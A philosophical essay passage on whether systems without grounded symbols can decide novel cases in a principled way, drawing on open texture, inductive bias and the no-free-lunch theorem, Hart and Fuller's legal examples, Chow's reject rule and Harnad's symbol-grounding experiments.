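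Many philosophers make an exception for words such as "gold" and "water". On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so science can settle new cases. Waismann still used gold as an example of open texture, imagining a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Chemists today would probably check its atomic number and call it gold if that was 79. Closer contact with the substance settles the question, but only for people who already agree that atomic number is what counts. Shapiro and Roberts doubt that there is a clear way to tell which words are meant to follow science. They also point out that how people classify things depends on their purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, but a biologist groups them with oranges.

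When a case of this kind turns up, speakers have to decide how the word applies, as courts do with the words of a statute. They may extend the word, let it have two uses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Not every new input is a problem, though. Shapiro and Roberts argue that a word only has to be clear in the situations where people use it, and the term "frozen peas" still clearly applies when the frozen peas come from a new supplier.

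### The islanders

In Waismann's example, you notice that you have a decision to make, but the philosopher Mark Wilson (1982) described speakers who never notice. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) adapts Wilson's example into one where the Druids live on an isolated island and the only flying things there are birds. They believe that only the things they call "aves" can fly and that all aves are living things. Nothing on the island has ever forced them to choose between "bird" and "flying thing" as the meaning of "ave".

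Then an aeroplane arrives. If a Druid called Edwin first sees it in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he decides it is not an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he believes he is using the word as he always has.

This time sensory contact does settle the question, but with opposite answers in the two stories. Edwin sees the same aeroplane in the air and on the ground in both, but the order differs. That order has nothing to do with what birds or aeroplanes are, so his choice is arbitrary in that it depends on something irrelevant, much as ELIZA's replies depended on which keyword ranked highest. Yet "ave" is a well-grounded word by any ordinary standard, since Edwin has been looking at aves all his life.

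Jackman thinks something similar has happened in zoology. Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a zebra native to Kenya. A few years later, they named a different-looking one in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and gradually shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, Jackman argues, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the entire species. The zebras in Kenya have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe do not, so whether "Grant's zebra has striped feet" was true would have depended on the route the explorers took.

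Jackman concludes from such cases that later use helps to fix what earlier speakers meant, a view called temporal externalism. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future* objects that Edwin could think his understanding was unchanged only if he already had a hidden belief that allowed for aeroplanes, which nobody could have in advance. I don't think this is decisive, since a person can intend to follow a club's rules without foreseeing the next amendment. But even if Jackman is right, his view doesn't help Edwin choose, because the later use that is supposed to settle the meaning has not happened yet when the aeroplane first appears.

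### A count with three features

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs generalise from examples, has an exact version of this problem. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program can't go beyond the examples it has seen unless it has a bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins).

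Suppose the warehouse program has to learn from a clerk's past decisions which parcels go on the top shelf. It gets three yes/no features of each parcel: fragile, small, and from abroad. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, 110 is a fragile, small, domestic parcel. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A category is any way of sorting those eight into "top shelf" and "not top shelf", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible categories.

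The clerk has dealt with five of the eight kinds of parcel. The table's last two columns show the results of applying two simple rules that fit all five decisions.

| Input | Clerk's decision | "And" rule: fragile and small | "Or" rule: fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | yes | yes | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes | yes |
| 011 | no | no | no |
| 001 | no | no | no |
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 010 | unseen | no | no |
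| 100 | unseen | no | yes |
| 101 | unseen | no | yes |

Three inputs are still unseen, so 2³ = 8 categories fit all the clerk's decisions so far. Four of those categories include any given unseen input and four exclude it, so a vote among them would always tie. If the clerk now rules on 010, four categories are left, and they still split two to two on both 100 and 101. As Riddle (1999) puts it in *Futility of Bias-Free Learning*, a learner without prior assumptions has "no rational basis" for classifying what it has not seen.

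The program could be given a bias, such as considering only "and" rules, which accept a parcel if it has every feature on some list. Two such rules fit the clerk's decisions: one requires only "fragile", and the other requires both "fragile" and "small". Both keep 010 off the top shelf, but they give different answers for 100 and 101. If the program must also choose the most specific rule, it uses the second, which rejects both 100 and 101.

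The other option is a program that considers only "or" rules, which accept a parcel if it has at least one listed feature. "Fragile or small" wrongly accepts 011, and "fragile or from abroad" wrongly accepts 001. The only list that fits contains "fragile" alone, so this program puts both 100 and 101 on the top shelf.

The clerk's decisions are the same for both programs, and the bias makes all the difference. The formal definition in Riddle (1999), in *Inductive Bias*, makes this clear. Let *D* be the labelled examples, *x* a new input, and *L*(*x*, *D*) the learner's verdict on it. The *inductive bias* of the learner is any minimal set of assumptions *B* such that, for every input and every set of examples, the verdict follows logically from the three together:

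(*B* ∧ *D* ∧ *x*) ⊢ *L*(*x*, *D*)

For the program with "or" rules, *B* is the assumption that the right category is an "or" rule. If you grant that, you can deduce that "100 goes on the top shelf". If you don't, the clerk's decisions don't support either answer.

The calculation does not depend on what "fragile" means. If you replaced the word with "poisonous" or a nonsense word, every number would stay the same. If you gave the program a camera and a set of scales so that it measured the parcels itself, there would still be eight inputs, five decisions and a tie on the rest.

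Still, a person who knows what the digits stand for is unlikely to be neutral about 100. A large, fragile parcel might be a mirror, which could fall and break if it were put on a top shelf. Knowing what the symbols stand for can therefore bias a person towards the "and" rule. But a programmer could give a program the same bias by adding the rule "nothing large goes up high", without giving it any information about mirrors.

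### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that no learner is best under one particular way of averaging. If each learner's errors on inputs it has not seen are averaged over all possible categories, with every category given the same weight, all learners get the same average.

In the parcel example, whatever verdicts a program gives on the three unseen inputs, one of the eight remaining categories matches all three, three match exactly two, three match exactly one, and one matches none. The average is therefore (3 + 6 + 3 + 0) / 8 = 1.5 correct out of three. The "and" program, the "or" program, and a program that reverses every verdict of the "or" program all average 1.5, as would flipping a coin.

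The standard reply is that the real world does not make every possible category equally likely. Giving them all the same weight assumes that the cases you have seen carry no information about the ones you haven't. Nearly all of those categories are patternless. With twenty yes/no features there are about a million possible inputs, and a typical category is like the result of tossing a coin for each one. Nobody could learn to predict new cases in such a world, with or without senses. In the real world, glass breaks whichever country it comes from, and learners that expect such regularities do much better than those that don't.

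I find this reply convincing but incomplete. It explains how some biases can be better than others, but not which ones are better or how a learner could acquire them. Picking the bias with the best record isn't enough, because "prefer simple rules" and "prefer simple rules until *t*" have had exactly the same success so far, which is Goodman's problem again. The theorem does establish that success on new cases depends on a match between the bias and the world, and this applies to a warehouse worker as much as to a program.

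### Natural properties, dispositions and practice

Philosophers have mostly tried to answer Kripke and Goodman by finding something besides past cases that favours "plus" and "green". Their proposals matter here because grounding might be part of the answer.

One proposal is that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* describes the view, common among philosophers influenced by David Lewis, that "green" marks objective similarities better than "grue" does. If words tend to refer to natural properties, "green" means green even though past use also fits "grue". The proposal might also explain why some biases succeed, since a learner that prefers natural properties will look for patterns that exist.

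But naturalness may give the wrong answer or no guidance. "Bird" is presumably a more natural category than "flying thing", so this view suggests that Edwin is mistaken if he calls the aeroplane an ave. Jackman would say that he isn't, because the islanders' practice could reasonably have developed either way. A property can also be natural without the speaker knowing it. Its naturalness might still fix what the word refers to, but it would not give the speaker the justification that Kripke wanted.

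Another proposal appeals to *dispositions*, meaning what someone would do if the occasion arose. You meant plus and not quus because you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three objections that Kripke's sceptic can make:

- **Your dispositions are finite.** Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those.
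- **People make systematic mistakes.** Smith always forgets to carry, so he gives 28 for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he has made no mistake and is correctly computing some other function.
- **A disposition concerns what you *would* say.** The sceptic wants to know what you *should* say.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered the objection that our dispositions are finite with the example of a glass, which would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, even though nobody can get it there. Perhaps you are likewise disposed to give the sum of numbers you will never reach. The philosopher Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would not have to change to break near Alpha Centauri, whereas you would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't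 mean that you have the potential to be world champion now.

These objections, whether or not they succeed, apply to machines as well as people. Like a person, a calculator is disposed to give sums, is finite and can malfunction. Grounding matters for words such as "cat", where the relevant disposition is to apply the word to cats, because a system without sensors could hardly have that disposition. But the problem of mistakes remains, because most people are also disposed to call some distant foxes "cats".

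Kripke offers a communal solution on Wittgenstein's behalf. He stops looking for a fact about Jones that makes him mean addition. Instead, other people say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not too bizarre. Such judgments are useful because, for example, if you want five apples, it helps to know that the grocer counts as you do.

Boghossian objects that the solution assumes what it was supposed to explain. "Say that Jones means addition only if his answers agree with ours" is itself a rule, and the sceptic can ask what would count as following it in the next case. For truly new inputs, the more serious difficulty is that a community's past use is also finite. The community can correct a child who calls a dog a cat, but when the first aeroplane flies over the island, the Druids are all in Edwin's position because none of them has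 an earlier case to consult.

Some of Wittgenstein's admirers think the search is a mistake. According to *Rule Following*, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that he never meant to produce a paradox, and was showing how the desire for a simple theory makes rule-following look mysterious. They may be right about Wittgenstein, but the tie over the parcels does not depend on any theory of meaning, so it would remain even without the paradox.

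### Where a good bias could come from

A defender of the argument about ungrounded symbols can accept that past cases don't settle a new one for anyone, so something else must. The defender can still make the narrower claim that people often settle new cases well, perhaps because their symbols are grounded. This leaves open whether grounding is one source of a good bias, the only source, or something else.

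There are good reasons to think grounding is at least one source of the bias that guides how a symbol is applied to new cases. People whose eyes group green things together will favour "green" over "grue", and someone who has dropped a mirror has a reason to keep the next one off the top shelf. But if grounding is only one source among several, a system without it could get an equally good bias from its programmers or its training.

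It is harder to argue that grounding is the only source of good biases, because the rule "nothing large goes up high" works in a program that has never dealt with a shelf. Perhaps the rule came from the programmer's experience with shelves, and every good bias goes back to somebody's experience of the world or to the evolution of creatures that had to survive in it. But if a program can inherit the benefit of that experience, it can choose well without its own symbols being grounded.

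Grounding may instead be what makes a system's verdict refer to mirrors and shelves, so that the verdict can be right or wrong. In that case, grounding may have little to do with bias. Even if an ungrounded program put every mirror in a sensible place, it would still be unclear whether it had decided anything about mirrors.

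## What makes a decision in a new case principled

A program might put every mirror in a sensible place by luck. Those choices would not be principled under premise 4 of the reconstructed argument, which requires the system to make them because of what the symbols stand for. Law is a good test of that premise because judges know what the words mean, and they have to decide cases that nobody foresaw and explain their decisions.

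### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart thought that people could not communicate with a general word unless it had a core of settled meaning. A "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds this core, much like the gaps that Waismann called open texture. In those cases the judge must use discretion, because the word does not dictate the choice.

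Hart thought that some choices were unacceptable. He described a judge who thinks of a standard vehicle and picks out three of its features: it normally travels on land, can carry a person, and can propel itself. If the judge treats these features as the definition, the rule forbids an electric toy car but allows bicycles and aeroplanes, whatever the consequences. Pomona College's course notes, *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), give a similar example, in which a judge generalises from past cases about four-wheeled land transport and ends up banning wheelchairs and admitting helicopters. Hart says that if decisions are this blind, "we might as well toss a penny". Such decisions depend on irrelevant features rather than chance, even though the judge understands the word "vehicle" as well as anyone.

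Another judge could reach the same verdict for a good reason. Hart mentions a case about whether a law against taking a stolen vehicle across state lines covered an aeroplane. In 1931 the United States Supreme Court decided that it did not, partly because a criminal law should give fair warning in words that ordinary people understand. We therefore can't tell from a verdict alone whether it was principled.

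In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958), a legal philosopher at Harvard, argued that even the easy cases in Hart's settled core depend on the rule's purpose. He asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. In his view, we know that a noisy car must stay out because the rule would exclude it whether its purpose was to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot.

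Fuller also imagined a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. An officer arrests a passenger who is sitting upright and gently snoring at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. He also arrests a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has slept in the station, yet Fuller suggests that a judge might reasonably fine the man with the blanket.

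Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the station the better example, because someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger is definitely asleep. He points out that Fuller's truck is a problem only because "vehicle" has a meaning apart from the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. In these examples, knowing the word's meaning reveals the problem but does not solve it.

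### The murderer's inheritance

A real case had clearer wording and a worse result. Francis Palmer, a farmer in New York, made a will in 1880 that left small sums to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Two years later, sixteen-year-old Elmer feared that his grandfather would change the will and poisoned him. Elmer then claimed the inheritance, and the daughters sued.

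In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Judge Earl, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, conceded that the statutes on wills, read literally, "give this property to the murderer", but he refused to read them that way. Their purpose was to carry out people's last wishes. To decide how far that purpose extended, Earl used an old test in which the judge imagines asking the lawmaker whether he meant to include this case, then gives the answer a reasonable person in the lawmaker's place would have given. Earl also relied on the common-law maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong.

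According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Gray argued in dissent that the legislature had specified exactly how people can make and revoke wills and left the courts no room to add exceptions. He also objected that taking the inheritance away would increase Elmer's punishment. Many American courts at first sided with Gray.

As Schauer notes, the majority and the dissent agreed about the plain meaning of the statute. Gray, who dissented, could also see why the result of applying it was repugnant. The two sides disagreed about whether a court may act on a law's purpose when its wording conflicts with that purpose, and a better grasp of the word "will" would not have helped either of them.

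The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the case to argue against Hart. He said that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that principles such as the one against profiting from wrong control the decision when the rules don't. He concluded that judges don't have the kind of discretion Hart described. According to Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, Dworkin held that even hard cases have one right answer, which an ideal judge called Hercules, with ample time to study the law, would always find.

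Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both this conclusion and the distinction between rules and principles behind it. A milder objection, in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart*, is that principles helped in *Riggs* but may not decide every case where Hart thought judges had a choice. Under the interpretation in MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, judges must take principles into account but probably don't have to give them any particular weight. If so, two conscientious judges could agree on every principle and still disagree about Elmer because one cares more about keeping wills predictable, even if an ideal judge like Hercules might know the correct weights.

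Knowing what the words stand for is not enough for a principled decision on either Hart's or Dworkin's view. Hart thinks the judge still has to choose, and Dworkin thinks the judge also needs the principles. A defender of premise 4 could reply that someone who misses a rule's purpose has not fully understood the rule. But then grounding "vehicle" in vehicles isn't enough, because the system also needs to know what the park is for.

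### Five tests

Five conditions seem to separate Earl and Gray from the judge who picks out features of cars:

1. The decision rests on a reason that the decider can state.
2. The reason bears on the purpose of the rule.
3. The decider treats like cases alike.
4. The answer changes if something relevant to the purpose changes.
5. The decider recognises that the case is new.

To see whether a system without intrinsic meaning could meet them, suppose a program controls the gate of Hart's park. An attendant types in what someone wants to bring in, how fast it will move and how much noise it will make. The program refuses any vehicle unless it will stay below a speed limit and a noise limit, which the programmer chose with Fuller's two purposes in mind. The program processes all of this only as shapes. It admits the memorial truck and prints that it did so because the truck will stand still and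 make no noise.

**A principled decision has a stated reason that produced it.** Printing a reason proves little, since a program could refuse everything on wheels and print "for safety" each time. It is hard to establish what produced a person's decision, too. The Historical Society of the New York Courts reports a suggestion by William Meyer, who wrote a book about *Riggs*, that the majority was driven by moral outrage that Elmer had served only four years for the murder. If Meyer is right, Earl's opinion may not give the reason that decided the case. The gate program's reason is easier to check, because anyone can read its rules and confirm that the two limits produced the answer.

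One test of a principled decision is whether the reason for it bears on the rule's purpose. The gate program passes this test for the truck but fails it for an ambulance, which breaks both limits and should obviously go in. Its programmer could add an exception for saving lives, but other cases would need other exceptions. Past decisions also don't settle a rule's purpose, just as they don't settle the meaning of its words. A record of refusing fast, noisy cars fits a concern for quiet, a concern for safety, or both. Earl's imaginary lawmaker is more flexible than any list, but a person or program using him needs to know a lot about what reasonable people want. The test does not require that knowledge to come from any particular source, and whether a program could get enough of it from a record of what people have wanted is an empirical question.

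The purpose does not have to be the system's own. Gray wrote that his conscience favoured the daughters, but he still put the legislature's purposes first. The purpose does not have to be good either. Hart has a failed poisoner say "I ought to have given her a second dose", and he points out that a Nazi court could choose its sentences intelligently in order to spread terror. Decisions like these are principled only in the thin sense that they serve an aim consistently. Perhaps a judge who serves other people's purposes must at least have a purpose of her own, such as doing her job well. That would explain why she decides the case at all, but the purposes of the park explain why she admits the truck and refuses the cars.

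One test of a principled decision is whether it treats **like cases alike**. Most programs pass a crude version of this test because they give the same output for the same input. (Block's conversation machine might not, because it picks at random.) But no two cases are alike in every way, so someone has to decide which differences matter. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) describes a man who stood to receive his victim's estate indirectly, through his wife, after she died too. The court treated the indirect route as irrelevant and applied *Riggs*. But a judge who decides by the number of wheels is also consistent, so this test excludes only some arbitrary choices.

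**Sensitivity to relevant changes.** This test is the most informative of the five because it shows what a decision depends on. *The Slayer Rule Revisited* (2012), an article by the law firm Farrell Fritz, reports that New York heirs who kill by accident or in self-defence keep their inheritance. In *Van Alstyne v. Tuffy* (1918), the court applied the principle even though nothing showed that the killer had wanted the victim's property. So the answer changes with the killer's guilt but not with a motive of gain, as you would expect if the purpose is to stop people from profiting by their crimes.

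The gate program passes a simple version of the test. It refuses the truck if the truck is going to drive around at 30 kilometres an hour, and its decision stays the same if the patriots paint the truck red. Levesque's pamphlet on addition also passes, since changing a digit changes the total by the right amount. The warehouse program fails when the cold store loses power. However, as the example of quus shows, no finite series of trials can establish that a system would pass in every case.

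**Recognising that the case is new.** Hart faults the blind judge for not seeing, or pretending not to see, that the case is not a standard one. But recognising this can't always be necessary, because the reader of Levesque's pamphlet adds a new list correctly without noticing that it is new. Recognition matters when the old rule might give a bad answer. A program with no rule for bees can easily flag the label "live bees". The passenger in Fuller's station is much harder to flag, because he is a perfect example of a sleeping person. He is new only in relation to the rule's purpose, so a program that merely compared him with past sleepers would find nothing unusual.

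A system without intrinsic meaning can therefore pass each test in some cases, and none of its failures so far is clearly due to the lack of meaning. Smith (1998) disagreed in *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*. In one of his examples, a hospital wrongly posts a notice that a nurse has had a highly infectious disease, and people assume it was AIDS when it was hepatitis. Her lawyer could sue for negligence, breach of contract, defamation or invasion of privacy, and the facts don't come labelled with any of these. Smith concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for legal reasoning, which he thought depends on perception and emotion. The example shows that a lawyer has to choose, but Smith's lawyer chooses whatever gives the client the best result, and a program could rank the four claims that way too.

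Gordon (1992), a lawyer who worked in AI, accepted much the same view of legal language in *Artificial Intelligence*, his defence of the field. He agreed that judgements about what ought to happen are central to deciding whether an event falls under a general term, and that nobody can build a scheme of concepts to classify all future events, but he did not infer that AI was impossible.

Premise 4 is therefore most plausible if meaning can be a reason indirectly, as it is with the calculator. The gate program's decision about the truck would be no worse even if a defender called it borrowed.

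### Declining to answer

A system that recognises that a case is beyond it can refer the case to someone else instead of guessing. The warehouse program could refer the bees to a supervisor, which would be principled if a wrong answer would do more harm than the delay. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the standard rule for choosing between answering and referring.

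Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and abstaining costs 0.2. If the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected cost of giving it is

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − *p* ≤ 0.2, so the system should answer only if *p* is at least 0.8. The expected penalty for answering is 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.3 at a confidence of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. In general, if the penalty is *E* for an error and *A* for abstaining, the threshold is 1 − *A*/*E*. If the penalty for mishandling the bees is 10 instead of 1, the program should ask the supervisor unless it is at least 98% confident.

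The purpose of the task determines the costs in this formula, and a system can apply the formula whether or not its symbols mean anything to it. But abstaining can cause harm, and it is not always an option. The French Civil Code forbids judges to refuse a case because the law does not cover it or is unclear. Gray wanted the legislature to decide whether murderers can inherit from their victims, but that would have let Elmer keep the farm in the meantime.

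A more serious difficulty is how to obtain *p*. A system's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. People usually check this on cases like those in the training data, and a system that is calibrated on those cases may not be calibrated on novel inputs.

Some programs even become more confident the further they get from anything familiar. Suppose that a program has learned from parcels of up to 20 kilograms whether one worker or two should carry them. It calculates its confidence in "two workers" for a parcel weighing *w* kilograms with a common formula:

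*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* − 10)/2))

For a 12-kilogram parcel, *p* is about 0.73, so under Chow's rule the program asks for help. For a 14-kilogram parcel, *p* is about 0.88, so it answers. It asks for help only between about 7.2 and 12.8 kilograms, where some past parcels needed two workers and others didn't. If someone delivers a 300-kilogram engine, the program answers "two workers" and estimates the chance that it is wrong at about 1 in 10⁶³.

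A programmer could make the program reject any weight above 20 kilograms. That would catch the engine, but not the label "frozen" after a power cut. The formula also divides all the program's confidence between "one worker" and "two workers", leaving none for the correct answer, a forklift.

### Options nobody had thought of

Ordinary decision theory has a similar gap. The agent lists the available actions and their possible outcomes, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and chooses the action with the highest average value. If the forklift is not on the list, the calculation cannot select it.

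In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø modelled what happens when the list grows. In their model, a state of the world specifies which outcome each action would have. If the actions are "one worker" and "two workers", and the outcomes are "safe" and "damaged", there are 2² = 4 states. Adding the outcome "someone gets hurt" makes 3² = 9 states, and then adding the forklift as a third action makes 3³ = 27.

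The agent then needs probabilities for the enlarged list. Karni and Vierø's conditions imply that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. For example, a worker thinks that an unlabelled crate contains machine parts (0.6) or books (0.4), and then learns that it might contain bees. If she gives bees a probability of 0.5, machine parts fall to 0.3 and books to 0.2, so the ratio is still three to two. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which would return her to 0.6 and 0.4 if she later ruled out the bees.

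The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), deny that rational agents must always keep the old ratios. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than being just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. The party would explain the visit if they are just good friends, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship. The counterexample is convincing because a new possibility can change what the old evidence supports.

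An agent may also suspect that the list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Karni and Vierø handled this case in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) by adding an outcome that amounts to "none of the above". Its probability reflects how strongly the agent expects a surprise, and its value reflects whether she dreads or welcomes one. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) starts from the observation that people can't control what fails to occur to them but seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A sensible warehouse manager awaiting the first delivery from a zoo might keep a room empty without knowing what it will be for.

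These models don't specify what probability to assign to the bees, or how bad to rate an outcome that nobody can yet describe. They also don't explain how anyone comes to think of the forklift, since they treat the new option as already on the list. Once the forklift is on the list, a system can do the calculation even if its symbols mean nothing to it. Someone who believes that principled choice in new cases requires meaning would do better to argue that only a system that knows what an engine is would think of a forklift.

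## Grounding through perception and action

If a system must know what an engine is to think of a forklift, we still need to explain what that knowledge consists of. Harnad argued that it requires at least the ability to recognize engines through the senses, and that the word "engine" must be connected to that ability. He proposed building this connection in three layers.

### From the eye to the word

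Harnad separates two things people do with what they see. *Discriminating* means judging whether two inputs are the same or different, and by how much. *Identifying* means giving one name to every member of a kind. You can tell two horses apart without knowing that either is a horse.

Discriminating between things requires only *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that things cast on the senses. The iconic representations of horses, for example, copy the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. The system compares two copies by laying one over the other and measuring the mismatch.

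These copies are useless for identifying things, because there are too many and they blend into one another. A horse seen from behind may look more like a donkey seen from behind than like the same horse from the side. The system therefore needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the *invariant features* of a kind, those that reliably distinguish its members from anything they could be confused with. Harnad thinks people are born with some of these filters but learn most of them, probably including the one for horses. He suggests that a neural network could learn them by naming the copies and adjusting its connections in response to feedback until the names are correct.

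"Horse" is then a response that the system reliably makes to horses. In Harnad's view, the name has no meaning until it can be combined with other names to state what belongs to which category. These combinations are the third layer, *symbolic representations*. In his zebra example, "horse" is grounded *directly*, because the system learned it from experience, while "zebra" is grounded *indirectly*, through the words in its description, "horse & stripes".

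This system handles "horse" partly by using a filtered image that still has some of the shape of a horse, whereas the man in Searle's robot gets only arbitrary characters from the camera. The premise that the system responds only to the arbitrary shapes of its symbols is therefore false of this design. This does not settle whether the design copes better with new inputs.

### An unfamiliar horse, a first zebra and a donkey

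Suppose a learner has met only plain-coated horses and horned cows with patches, and then meets an unfamiliar chestnut mare. The learner's internal copy of the mare is new, but the filter ignores most of it and responds to the features that separated earlier horses from cows. If the mare has those features, the learner calls it a horse. The mechanism was designed to handle new instances of a known kind, such as this one.

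The first zebra a learner sees is a new combination, so she needs the description of a zebra as a horse with stripes to name it. Her horse filter and her stripes filter must both accept the animal, and whether the horse filter does depends on how she has been telling horses from cows. If she relied on horns, the filter accepts the zebra and she names it correctly. If she relied on plain coats, the filter rejects the zebra and she can't name it from the description. Both features worked equally well on the animals she had already seen, so her inductive bias determines which one she uses.

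When the learner first sees a donkey, she calls it a horse because it has no horns and a plain coat, even though the mechanism is working normally. Harnad allows for such errors. He writes that the network learns from "the sample of confusable alternatives it has encountered" and settles the confusion only "provisionally". Once someone corrects the learner, she can start to use ear length as well, though a mule may confuse her again.

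Harnad borrows a more extreme example from Kripke. People might name a shiny yellow metal "gold" and later discover that fool's gold has every feature they had been using to identify it. Harnad says that "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out, even if every earlier sample had been fool's gold. That may be true of the word in the long run, but the first donkey appears before any correction is made. The reply also relies on what people were trying to pick out, which is outside the three layers.

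Other critics doubted that the invariant features exist, since images of horses that are grazing, lying down or galloping away may have nothing in common. Harnad replied that there must be such features, or we couldn't identify horses as well as we do, and that nobody had looked for them properly. But a network could also identify horses from a mix of cues, none of which every horse shares. It would still sort familiar animals, though it would be harder to predict how it would classify a new kind.

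The mechanism explains less about Harnad's example of the forgotten telephone, because a filter that detects telephones works only while the telephone is in view. A child might learn that things stay put by going back into rooms and finding them there. Harnad left such activity out of his account, saying he expected an account of movement to resemble the one he gave of the senses.

### Toil and theft

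In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000) tested Harnad's zebra scheme on a small scale. They examined whether a network that learns a name only from other names can then apply it to visual input. They called learning by trial, error and feedback "toil", and learning from a description "theft", because the learner gets the category without doing the work.

They used ten small neural networks with different random starting connections. Each had an artificial retina of 49 units, six units for names, and five units between input and output. The images showed circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, with 64 of each in various sizes and positions. Training had three stages:

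1. The network learned to respond to each image with the largest example of the same shape, over 10,000 passes through the images.
2. It learned to produce the name of the shape as well, over 2,000 passes.
3. It received no images, only pairs of names such as "circle" with "symmetric" or "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and learned to repeat both. This took 1,000 passes.

(Ellipses are symmetric too in the ordinary sense. Here the word amounts to "as tall as it is wide".)

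The researchers then showed the images alone. No image had appeared with the word "symmetric", yet eight of the ten networks gave the right new name to at least half the images of every shape. Overall, 92% of the new names were correct. Control networks skipped the second stage, so they learned that "circle" goes with "symmetric" without having connected "circle" to circles. Only three of the ten control networks met the same standard, and 63% of their answers were correct. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%.

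Cangelosi and colleagues point out that the category was partly "prepared". After the first stage, the networks' internal states for circles and squares were already closer together (0.82 on the researchers' distance measure) than those for any pair that mixed the two groups (1.12 to 1.42). A category that cut across those similarities would have been a harder test.

All these images had also appeared in training. A second experiment tested networks on images of animals they had never seen. The networks first learned to name horses, turtles, stripes and spots, and then learned from names alone that "horse" with "stripes" is "zebra" and "turtle" with "spots" is "sportoise". Eight of the ten networks, but none of the control networks, correctly named at least half of the images of each new animal.

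The zebra result is weaker than this comparison suggests. The article reports that 83% of answers were right in the main group and 7% in the control group, but the 7% doesn't match the scores it lists for each network. Those scores average 78% in the main group and 61% in the control group for zebras, and 90% and 10% for sportoises. Six control networks named at least half the zebras correctly, but none of those six named any sportoises correctly. Networks that answer "zebra" to nearly everything would produce this pattern, so the sportoises provide most of the evidence that grounding made a difference.

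*The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* (Cangelosi and Harnad, 2002) describes a simulation in which networks control foragers on a grid of 400 squares with 40 mushrooms. Foragers should eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom has both features, they should also return to it later. Three other features are irrelevant. Each generation has 100 foragers, and the 20 most successful have five offspring each. The offspring inherit none of what their parents learned.

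For 200 generations, all the foragers learned to eat and mark by toil, and to make a distinct call for each action. In the next ten generations, they also had to learn when to return. Toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features, while thieves received only the calls. The best thieves returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for the best toilers. In ten populations that started with equal numbers of toilers and thieves, the thieves took over completely in under ten generations.

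A thief has an easier task because somebody else has already done the sorting, and the calls leave out the irrelevant features. If a mushroom appeared with a poison that no forager had met, there would be no call for the thief to learn from. Cangelosi and colleagues make a similar point about their descriptions, which researchers who already knew the categories supplied as "a kind of 'Deus ex Machina'". Theft therefore works for things that are new to the thief but not to everyone, and the first creature to meet a new kind has to learn it by toil.

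### How many words need direct grounding

Theft also requires some words that were not learned by theft. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008) examines how many are needed by treating a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. It assumes that a reader can learn a word only if they know every word in its definition, which is much stricter than Liu's requirement of a link to one grounded word. A *grounding set* is a set of words from which a reader can learn all the others in the dictionary by looking them up.

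Their example is a dictionary of fifteen words. Suppose that you already know "bad", "light", "not" and "thing":

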